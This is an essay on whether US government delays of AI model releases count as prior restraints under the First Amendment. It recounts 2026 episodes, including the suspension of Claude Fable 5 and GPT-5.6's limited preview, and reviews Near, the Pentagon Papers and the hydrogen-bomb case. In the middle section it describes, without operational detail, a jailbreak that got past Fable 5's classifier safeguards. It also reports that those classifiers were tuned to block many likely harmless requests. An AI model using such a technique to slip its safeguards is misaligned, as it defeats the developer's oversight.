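# Government Delays Before AI Model Releases Compared With Liability Afterwards

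## The two approaches and the events of 2026

A government that fears what a new artificial intelligence (AI) model might do can order or press the developer to delay its release. It can also rely on liability afterwards, through damages or penalties that apply only once a model has been released and caused harm, or once its developer has broken a duty. American free-speech law treats official bans on communication in advance with far more suspicion than punishments that follow it. Whether the law should make the same distinction for AI models became a practical question in 2026, when the US government began to hold models back.

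A developer might finish a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. A hospital could use it to find and patch holes in its own network, but a criminal could use it to find the same holes first. If officials delay the release for 30 days, they get a month to test the model, and the hospital gets a month to patch if it is among the few allowed early access. Nobody knows at the start whether the model is dangerous, so everyone else has to wait even if it turns out to be harmless. If the developer instead releases the model at once and must pay for any break-in it makes possible, nobody has to wait, and the developer owes no damages if the model is harmless. But the hospital would receive money only after its systems had gone down, and only if someone could trace the attack to the model and the developer could afford to pay.

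### How developers release a model

The imagined model is a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, points out that this limit moves, so a model can drop out of the category without changing. The think tank considers three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the clear leaders, and says that other American firms and Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also building frontier models.

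Training a model produces its weights, the billions of learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a private copy, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

In a hosted release, the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. Users send requests over the internet, and the developer can watch for misuse, add new filters later, or shut the model off. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall them after that, because the copies are on other people's machines.

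A developer can also choose a staged release, in which a few selected users get the model before others do. The US government calls organisations that may use a model before the public "trusted partners", which would include the hospital with the month's head start. Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, the models at the centre of the events of 2026, all ran on their developers' servers.

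### Mythos Preview and the first refusal

The first staged release discussed here was the developer's own idea. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations the model Claude Mythos Preview to help them secure important software. The eleven outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic kept the model from the public because, it said, AI could now beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws.

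Later that month, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, bringing the total to roughly 120 organisations. The White House opposed the plan, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which relays an anonymous official's remarks to Bloomberg. The reported objections concerned security and a supposed shortage of computing power to serve so many users. A company spokesperson denied the shortage, saying "Compute is not a constraint" in a statement in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), which also mentioned collaborative talks with the government about giving more organisations access.

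Relations between the government and Anthropic were already poor. According to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), they had only just begun to recover from a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its software without conditions. The Pentagon had tried to brand the company a "supply chain risk", and the two were still in court over it in June.

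Anthropic went along with the refusal. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the White House had the legal authority to refuse but thought it would have been unwise for the company to test this. He added that European officials had been pressing for access for their own key firms, so the refusal also determined which countries' companies could use the model to defend themselves. By then the White House was considering a broader procedure for vetting models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, already tested new models by agreement with the big developers, but until then the results had carried no consequences.

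### Executive Order 14409

President Trump was due to sign an order on the subject on 21 May. He rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR compared that draft with the version he signed on 2 June and found them much alike. The main change shortened the government's early look at a model from as many as 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

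The signed text, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified set of tests of AI models' cyberattack and defence abilities, and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", a narrower class than frontier models in general because it depends only on cyber ability. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its unfinished model qualifies, give the government access to the model, and work with officials to select the trusted partners who would get it early.

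Press accounts differ from the order on when the government's 30 days end. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the government gets access up to 30 days before "release", and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes previews before models reach the public. Under the order, access lasts up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", a step that comes before public release.

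The difference could be large for the imagined model. In the press version, the government's early access ends when everyone gets the model. Under the order's wording, the hospital gets it on day 30, and the order doesn't limit how long the hospital and the other partners can have it before everyone else. The government could have the model for 30 days and the partners for another 60 without violating the order.

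The same section expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing new models. A separate clause preserves federal agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Fable 5 and the letter of 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic, its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

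Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter contained no specifics about the danger. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell its users' nationalities in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

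Trade lawyers call this kind of document an is-informed letter. Commerce uses it to tell a single company that it needs an export licence, and the requirement takes effect immediately, without the public comment that a new regulation would need. The department had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Applying one to people who only send requests to a model on an American server was new, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the export-control authority for doing so as novel. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside.

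Anthropic complied but objected that the block came without a transparent process set out in statute, and that it rested on a finding so minor that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. The company did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power in an essay that month.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

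The main factual dispute in the episode is how small the finding was. Both sides agree that someone had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that makes its safeguards fail, and that the government had heard about it. Anthropic later confirmed that the jailbreak was found by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

The government's version reached the public mainly through Sacks, who had by then left the White House. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks described the source as a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government. He said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the export controls were a reluctant last resort. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Press reports that Mayer Brown drew on also said that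 it gave access to Fable's unrestricted cyber abilities, such as finding previously unknown flaws and writing working code to exploit them.

Anthropic's first account, on the evening of the letter, was nearly the opposite. The company said the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

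On 30 June, Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw, a detail its first statement had left out. Anthropic had then run the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, among others, could identify the same vulnerabilities. On the single exploit, all eight models Anthropic tried matched Fable, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

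Anthropic said Fable's safeguards blocked such work as a safety margin. The safeguards use classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and stop anything that looks harmful. The company had tuned them to stop a wide range of probably harmless requests as well. It argued that the Amazon technique had only unblocked requests within that margin. Even so, it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often.

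These tests are the most detailed public evidence, but they come from Anthropic, whose product was off the market. They make a strong case that the report itself contained nothing attackers could not already get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence of what the same trick might have drawn out of Fable on a harder target, which is presumably what worried officials. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to its strongest models. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's own testers at CAISI examined both the old safeguards, whose failure had prompted the department's letter, and the new ones, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

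Sacks's claim about the refusal is harder to judge, and the public record doesn't settle it. Neither of Anthropic's statements mentions a request to fix or withdraw the model before the letter came. The company may have thought it had been given too little to act on, or the two sides may remember the same conversation differently.

### GPT-5.6 and the lifting of the controls

While Fable was off, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one for science and technology policy, asked the company to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch before it happened. (Mythos Preview was already in use when the White House objected to its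 spread.) A source told Axios the request was due to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the letter to Anthropic, wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

OpenAI agreed and released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach and that he hoped for a full release a couple of weeks later. He said publicly that the company had planned an open launch. It is debatable how voluntary the delay was, since Anthropic's models were still switched off. According to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress, the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began.

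Also on 26 June, Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. It exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the approved organisations as ones that run and defend critical infrastructure in the United States. Fable 5, the public version, which had stronger safeguards, stayed under the controls until the government lifted them on 30 June. Users around the world regained access to Fable on 1 July, after 19 days without it.

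Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick's announcement that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised staff to work alongside the testers and a significant share of computing power for government research.

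### The unpublished framework

The order's 60-day deadline was 1 August. Two days later a White House official told reporters that the voluntary framework had been finished on time, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) added that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials presented the framework to a wider group of companies. Fortune (2026) reported that those present agreed to it, but that the administration did not plan to share it with anyone else.

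Outsiders know the framework's contents only through people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. It expressly disclaims any restriction on open-weight models after their release. During a 30-day review, the models are kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several agencies take part, with no single office in charge, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. It is unclear from these details whether the 30 days end with release to partners, as in the order, or with release to the public.

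The nonprofit group Protect Democracy requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request federal records. It sued on 1 September, also seeking the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government responded in mid-September with 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that these pages revealed the framework "very partly". The group then narrowed its request.

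The National Cyber Director's office answered the narrower request on 30 October. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every one. The refusal came with an index describing the records, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through it. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government cited a draft executive order from 24 May, also secret, as its legal authority. The stated reasons for withholding the records include grave damage to national security, confidential business information and the privacy of presidential deliberations.

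The public also cannot learn much from the government's own testers. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, CAISI, since renamed, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Officials have recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

As of early December 2026, no outlet has reported the framework's publication. Nearly all of the other 28 records in the index are emails to AI developers that name the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. The earliest is dated 25 June, the day before GPT-5.6 went to its first users and five weeks before the framework was complete. The latest is dated 17 September.

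## What counts as a prior restraint

Zvi Mowshowitz used the term "prior restraint" in the title of his post about the Mythos refusal, but courts use it more narrowly. A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that forbids communication in advance. A subsequent punishment is a fine, prison sentence or award of damages that a court imposes afterwards. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars laws "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press", limits both, but prior restraints more strictly.

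The definitions suggest that timing separates a prior restraint from later liability. That is roughly true for newspapers, although the order in the leading case came after nine issues had already gone on sale. Timing is a less reliable guide for AI models because developers keep running and updating them after launch.

### Press licences, Blackstone and *Near v. Minnesota*

In sixteenth- and seventeenth-century England, the government licensed every press and printer, and nobody could lawfully publish without approval from a government or church censor. In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court traced the doctrine of prior restraint to this system. A printer who skipped the censor broke the law even if the book was harmless. Parliament let the licensing system lapse in 1695, but printers could still go to prison for what they had published.

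William Blackstone, the judge whose *Commentaries* summarised English law in the 1760s, based his definition of press freedom on that history. Liberty of the press, he wrote, "consists in laying no previous restraints upon publications". Anyone could publish any opinion, but an author who published something "improper, mischievous or illegal" had to take the consequences. This definition left governments quite free to punish authors after publication.

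American courts kept Blackstone's distinction between restraint before publication and punishment afterwards, but rejected his view that press freedom means only freedom from prior restraint. The Supreme Court's *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) repeats an old criticism of that view, that press freedom would be "a mockery and a delusion" if officials could punish harmless publications. The First Amendment therefore also limits punishment after publication, though less strictly than it limits prior restraint.

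*Near* arose from a 1925 Minnesota law that treated a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. In the autumn of 1927 a Minneapolis paper, *The Saturday Press*, ran nine issues claiming that a gangster controlled the city's gambling and bootlegging, and that the police chief was in league with gangsters. The articles also attacked Jews as a group. The county attorney, whom the paper had accused of failing to act, asked a court to shut it down. The court permanently barred the publisher, Jay Near, from producing a newspaper of that kind. If he disobeyed, he faced a fine of up to $1,000 or a year in jail for contempt of court. He could defend himself by proving his charges were true, but only if he also showed he had published them with good motives and for justifiable ends.

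Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes, writing for a five-to-four majority, looked at how the law worked in practice. Minnesota's order stopped Near's tenth issue, and any later one that criticised officials, unless he could satisfy a judge about it, which Hughes called "the essence of censorship". The order could pass for a penalty because it came after the nine issues, but Minnesota hadn't fined Near for those. The officials could still sue him for libel, and the state could still prosecute him for it.

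Hughes allowed exceptions. A government could stop a newspaper from printing troopships' sailing dates or troops' locations in wartime, and it could also act against obscenity and incitement to violence. But *Near* established that an injunction, a court order to do or not do something, could be a prior restraint just as a censor's licence could.

### The bar for an outright ban

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a case about informal official pressure on booksellers, the Court wrote that any system of prior restraints bears a "heavy presumption" against its validity. Under this presumption against prior restraints, a court treats the restraint as unconstitutional unless the government can justify it.

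The best-known test of the presumption came eight years later, when the government asked the courts to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of decision-making on Vietnam. The Supreme Court ruled against the government six to three in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), four days after hearing argument. In an unsigned opinion of less than a page, the Court repeated the presumption and held that the government had not met its burden, but did not say what would have met it.

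The justices disagreed about when, if ever, the government could stop a newspaper from publishing news. Hugo Black and William Douglas thought it never could. William Brennan would have allowed it only on proof that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a troopship at sea. He required this proof even for temporary orders that only gave judges time to think. Potter Stewart, joined by Byron White, voted against the government because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people".

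Later judges and lawyers usually quote Stewart's sentence as the test, and some credit it to the whole Court, although only Stewart and White signed it. It carries more weight than two signatures would suggest because three justices dissented, so Stewart and White held the two votes the government still needed for a majority.

The word "surely" makes the test hard to meet as much as the required amount of damage does. Stewart was convinced that the government was right to want some of the documents kept secret. White went further and expected publication to do substantial damage to the public interest. But both voted to let the newspapers print. White added that the government could still prosecute the newspapers after losing the injunction. On his view, the Constitution allowed it to imprison a publisher for an article it had failed to block, and he went through the criminal laws that might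 apply.

### Confiscating a bookseller's business

In *Alexander*, the distinction between prior restraint and later punishment arose over a criminal sentence. Ferris Alexander had sold pornography for more than 30 years through about 13 shops in Minnesota. A jury found four magazines and three videotapes obscene and convicted him of racketeering and obscenity offences. The trial court sentenced him to six years in prison, fined him $100,000, and ordered him to give up his businesses and almost $9 million. The confiscated stock included magazines and films that no court had found obscene.

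Alexander argued that the confiscation was a prior restraint because it closed his business and so prevented future sales of lawful material. The Supreme Court disagreed. Quoting a legal treatise, Chief Justice William Rehnquist defined prior restraints as "administrative and judicial orders forbidding certain communications" issued before those communications are due to occur. The confiscation order did not forbid Alexander to sell anything in future or require him to seek approval first. He could open a new shop the next day with other money without being held in contempt.

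Justice Anthony Kennedy objected in dissent that the government could now destroy an entire stock of lawful books and films over a single past offence, and that every bookseller would choose stock with that danger in mind. The majority accepted that cautious booksellers might censor themselves, but did not think this turned a punishment into a prior restraint.

The two cases are slightly in tension. Hughes had told courts to judge a law by its "operation and effect", and confiscation affects a bankrupt bookseller much as a ban would. Under *Alexander*, a penalty large enough to put an AI developer out of business would still be a subsequent punishment, as long as the law left the company free to release the same model again if it could raise the money.

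### Bans and licences

Rehnquist's definition covers outright bans and licensing schemes. A ban forbids a particular communication, as the injunction against Near did. Under a licensing scheme, the communication can go ahead once an official approves it. Almost every proposal to delay AI model releases is a form of licensing.

In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Alex Mark of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute apply the distinction to AI, calling an outright ban a "classic" prior restraint and a licensing scheme an "administrative" one. A ban has to overcome the heavy presumption by meeting something like Stewart's test. For a licence, courts look mainly at procedure, asking whether the official has clear standards and a short deadline, whether the applicant can get a court to review a refusal, and whether the government has to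 justify the refusal. These are the Freedman safeguards, after *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. Courts are more lenient still with a licence that regulates only the time, place or manner of speech, regardless of its content.

On this basis, Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a well-designed approval scheme for AI models even if the First Amendment protects those models. In its introduction to Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the institute that supervised the work calls the analysis a starting point and says the subject is outside its team's expertise.

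Licensing was the original form of prior restraint, yet oddly it now faces the gentler test, and Mark and Scher may be relying on that test too much. In the Pentagon Papers case, the government could point to film-licensing cases in which courts had tolerated short holds. Brennan answered in a footnote that those cases involved obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect. A brief hold on a film gives a court time to decide whether the film is protected. But if releasing an AI model is protected speech, officials who hold one back as dangerous would be stopping protected speech because of what it might lead to, as the government tried to do with the Pentagon Papers. If they then refuse the licence for good, the developer is in the same position as if a judge had banned the release, and could reasonably ask for Stewart's test. No court has decided which test would apply to a refused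 AI model.

### The hydrogen-bomb article

A federal court has only once stopped a magazine from publishing on grounds like those officials now give for holding back AI models. The magazine was *The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly, which planned in 1979 to print "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". The article was 3,350 words, according to Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*.

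Its author, Howard Morland, was a freelance journalist with no security clearance who had taken only a few undergraduate science courses. He spent six months reading public sources and, with the government's permission, visiting weapons plants and interviewing their staff. From this he worked out the main idea of the weapon, which is that radiation from an ordinary atomic explosion compresses a separate stage of fusion fuel. He and his editors wanted to show that official secrecy about nuclear weapons did not protect the country and kept citizens out of the debate.

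In February the magazine sent the text to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that much of it was secret under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, the government sued, and on 9 March Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order against publication.

Later that month Warren replaced it with a preliminary injunction, meant to last until a full trial. In his opinion for the United States District Court in Wisconsin, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), he accepted that some of the information was already public and that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base and many skilled scientists. But he found that no public source correctly described the type of design the United States used, and that the article could help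 a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. Only five countries had one at the time. He saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

Warren gave three reasons for treating the case differently from the Pentagon Papers. He wrote that the Papers were historical documents and that the government had shown little danger from them beyond embarrassment. In this case, Congress had also passed a specific law against disclosing the information. That law is probably his strongest point, because White had stressed in 1971 that the government was acting without one. Warren's account of the Papers is less convincing, because White had expected their publication to do substantial damage.

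These legal points rested on Warren's comparison of the two mistakes he could make, which he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the magazine's rights, though a later court could correct him, while wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war. He compared publishing the design to publishing troop movements in wartime, the exception from *Near*.

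Warren said that the government had met Stewart's test, but he seems to have applied a weaker one. Stewart had asked whether damage would "surely" and immediately follow. Warren found that the article "could" speed up another country's work, and his formal conclusions referred to a "likelihood" of immediate injury. A country that read the article would still need years of engineering before it could test a bomb.

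The information came out despite the injunction. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report with detailed weapon designs on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory. Warren refused to lift the injunction, reasoning that the government had declassified the report by mistake. The lawsuit also revealed information, because the government's sworn statements implied that Morland had the design largely right. Scientists at another government laboratory complained about this in a letter to a senator, and a student newspaper at Berkeley printed the letter in June.

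Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, set out his own design in a letter, without having seen Morland's article. The government got an order to stop the Berkeley paper from printing the letter, but the *Madison Press Connection* printed it on 16 September. With the information out, the government dropped its cases as pointless before an appeals court could rule. The magazine had been under court orders for six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc.* records that Morland's article ran in the November issue. In 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

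The 1979 ruling is one trial judge's preliminary order, which no other court has to follow. Mark and Scher think a ban on publishing AI research would be harder to defend, because the judge could rely on known facts about what hydrogen bombs do. They see no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative danger, even one that threatens human survival.

### Classifying government measures on AI

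The distinction between prior restraint and subsequent punishment matters for AI measures only if releasing a model is a form of speech, which is disputed. If it is, *Near* and *Alexander* suggest a practical test based on what a developer would have to do to break the law. A developer violates a prior restraint by releasing a model without permission or against an order, even if the model is harmless. Under subsequent punishment, the offence is releasing a model that a court later finds unlawful, or failing in some other duty.

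| Measure | How the developer breaks the law | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day government review before release | Releasing before the review ends | Prior restraint |
| Recall three days after launch, with a ban on further distribution | Distributing the model after the order | Prior restraint |
| Duty to test before release, backed only by fines | Releasing an untested model | Subsequent punishment, unless an official must approve the results |
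| Law against releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk | Releasing a model that a court later judges too risky | Subsequent punishment |
| Court injunction after the model has caused harm | Disobeying the injunction | Prior restraint |
| Compulsory audit | Refusing the auditor | Neither, unless release depends on passing |

Suppose the law forbids the developer of the imagined flaw-finding model to release it until officials have had it for 30 days. If the officials can then block the release, this is a licensing scheme, and Mark and Scher classify rules on access through a developer's servers the same way as rules on publishing weights. If the developer may release on day 31 whatever the officials find, the rule is milder, but it is still a prior restraint until it expires, because releasing on day 10 is an offence. A rule that only required the developer to hand over a copy, and let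 it release at any time, would not be a prior restraint. Executive Order 14409 does not create one on its face either, because its 30-day period is voluntary.

**A recall after launch.** This is close to what happened to Fable 5. The Commerce Department's letter required a licence before any foreign national could use the model from then on, rather than penalising Anthropic for the launch, much as the Minnesota court had restricted future issues of *The Saturday Press*. Recalling a hosted model always restricts future communications, because each answer is a new communication from the developer's servers. For an open-weight model, an order could stop only further downloads from the developer.

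The government might reply that it was recalling a product for a fault unrelated to speech. That argument concerns whether the First Amendment applies, and it would work equally well for an order issued before launch. Confiscating a developer's computers after a criminal conviction would be different, because under *Alexander* the company could put the model on other machines the next day.

Under a duty to test, the developer must test its model before release, but then decides for itself whether to go ahead. If a regulator later seeks a fine, the developer can argue in court that its tests were good enough.

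The duty could still be a prior restraint even though only fines back it. Near also risked only a fine or jail if he disobeyed the injunction. One of the criminal laws that White listed in the Supreme Court's Pentagon Papers case required the commanding officer's permission to publish photographs of certain military sites, with a fine of up to $1,000 or a year in prison for publishing without it. A testing duty would also become a licence requirement if the developer had to wait for an official to accept its results. A law that prescribes tests lasting a month is harder to classify, because it delays the developer as long as a 30-day review would, but no official can refuse permission. A court would probably still call this a punishment scheme, but the developer could quote Hughes on judging laws by their effect.

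**A law against unreasonable risk.** Such a law works much like libel law. The developer releases the model and is liable if a court later finds that the risk was unreasonable. The law may frighten a cautious company into holding back a harmless model, particularly if the meaning of "unreasonable" is unclear. *Alexander* treats this self-censorship as an effect of punishment rather than a prior restraint, though a company could still challenge the law as too vague. If the law also lets a state attorney general ask a court to stop a planned release, the resulting injunction would be a prior restraint, even though the rule behind it is an ordinary prohibition. Classifying a bill therefore requires reading its section on remedies.

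An injunction can be a prior restraint even when it follows harm and a trial. Suppose criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's network, and the hospital sues the developer and wins. An award of damages is subsequent punishment, but an order to stop offering the model is a prior restraint. Rehnquist named permanent injunctions as classic examples of prior restraints.

The developer might lose an appeal. The Supreme Court said in *Alexander* that the usual fault in its obscenity cases was that officials had seized material before a judge had found it obscene. An injunction limited to what a court has already found unlawful avoids that fault. Justice White also noted in 1971 that American law accepts some orders against future speech, such as injunctions against copying a copyrighted work and orders against unfair methods of competition.

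An audit is not a prior restraint if the company can keep releasing models while the auditor inspects its records and safeguards. The company might have other objections, for instance if the law made it publish the auditor's criticisms. But if the law forbids release until the auditor signs a certificate, the auditor is doing the job of a licensing official, even when employed by a private firm.

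Secrecy rules for AI research can also be either prior restraints or punishments after publication, depending on how the government enforces them. The Pentagon Papers were already classified when newspapers obtained them, but classification alone did not prevent the newspapers from printing them. The government had to choose between seeking an injunction before publication and prosecuting afterwards.

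### The European approach

European human-rights law does not start from a presumption against prior restraints. The leading case concerned *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of Peter Wright, a former officer of the British security service. In June 1986 *The Observer* and *The Guardian* ran short articles about Wright's allegations of misconduct in the service. From July 1986 to October 1988, English courts banned both newspapers from publishing more of his material.

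In *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991), the European Court of Human Rights judged the bans under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. Article 10 allows restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society" for purposes such as national security, and it lets states license broadcasters and cinemas. The court concluded that Article 10 does not prohibit prior restraints as such. It applied the same necessity test as it would to a fine, but said that the dangers of prior restraints call for "the most careful scrutiny". This was especially so for the press, because news is "a perishable commodity" and even a short delay can make it worthless.

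The European Court of Human Rights then divided the ban into two periods. The majority found the first, up to the end of July 1987, justified. When the ban began, *Spycatcher* existed only in manuscript, nobody knew exactly what it would reveal, and publication would have made a later trial about its secrecy pointless. Judge Pekkanen, dissenting in part, rejected even this part of the ban. An American court applying Stewart's test would very likely have rejected it too, because the English judges acted on a risk of damage rather than near certainty.

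By the second period, the book was on sale in the United States. According to Statewatch's *Freedom of expression*, the injunctions were no longer justified once the information was public. A European government that held back an AI model would face a similar problem if people could get the same abilities from a rival model. Anthropic said that rival models could also find the flaws Fable 5 had found.

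## Why courts distrust restraint in advance

European judges apply the same test to a ban and a fine, but American judges start out against the ban, for reasons drawn mostly from experience with printers, film censors and parade permits. Yale law professor Thomas Emerson collected those reasons in *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* (1955). He compared two ways of enforcing the same rule. A city that may lawfully ban obscene films can require every cinema to submit its films to a board, or it can prosecute a cinema that shows an obscene one. Emerson thought the board would suppress more, even under the same definition of obscenity.

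Alexander Bickel, who argued the Pentagon Papers case for *The New York Times*, later wrote that a criminal statute "chills" speech while a prior restraint "freezes" it. The Supreme Court took up the contrast in 1976, explaining in a passage quoted by *News Media and the Law* that a penalty takes effect only after appeals are over, whereas a restraint takes effect immediately. The newspaper's conduct fits this contrast. William Mayton's *Toward a Theory of First Amendment Process* (1982) reports that the *Times* announced during the case that it would not abide by an ambiguous espionage law but would obey an injunction.

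Blocking speech in advance does the most damage when officials block the wrong things. Most arguments against prior restraint are attempts to explain why officials would make that mistake more often than courts that punish speech afterwards. Some of those arguments apply to AI models much better than others.

### How much a review catches

Prior review covers every work in its field, including harmless and routine ones, whereas a prosecutor usually looks only at works that someone has complained about. Emerson concluded that officials suppress more works under prior review because they rule on more of them.

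Mayton replied that the threat of punishment reaches everyone too. In Atlanta, a district attorney kept prosecuting distributors of magazines, books and films he considered obscene until they agreed to stop selling them. In return, he dropped about forty pending cases. The distributors gave in because they could not afford to defend themselves, not because judges and juries had found the material obscene.

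There are far fewer frontier models than books or films, so a small team of specialists could examine each one properly. But holding back one model by mistake stops much more communication than wrongly banning one film. When the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, the company also cut off users who had never asked the model about software security.

### Predicting harm

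A censor has to predict a publication's effects before the public has read it, while a court hearing a libel case can find out who read the article and what happened to the person it attacked. Vincent Blasi's *Toward a Theory of Prior Restraint* (1981) objected to judging speech in the abstract in this way, and Mayton concedes that a judge asked to stop future speech may have to guess. But he answers that a judge can read a finished book before it goes on sale. He adds that for some harms, such as those the government feared from the hydrogen-bomb article, waiting for evidence means letting the harm happen.

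Testing before release makes an AI model more like the finished book. Officials could give the imagined flaw-finding model a copy of the hospital's software and count the flaws it finds. This would show them a good deal about its abilities, but the damage also depends on how many criminals use it, whether the developer catches them, and how fast hospitals patch their software, none of which the test would measure.

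In the Fable dispute, officials had more than a prediction. The model had been public for three days, and they had heard about a working jailbreak. They still had to judge how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do. Running the same tasks on rival models could help answer that, but Anthropic published its detailed comparison only after 18 days under the controls. The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the controls, quotes a security researcher who had read the findings and said the testers were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI".

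Anthropic was also relying on a forecast. In a statement reprinted in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), the company accepted that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It planned to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch successful attacks by monitoring, for which it kept customers' data for 30 days. It also said it had received no reports of a worrying jailbreak that led to harm. That is weak evidence so soon after launch, because a careful attacker might need longer than three days and a victim might not notice for months.

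Officials may also have feared that a China-linked group had got into Mythos and could copy its abilities. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report of this fear, but the report rests on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue. If the report is right, comparing how well different models find software flaws doesn't address the government's main concern.

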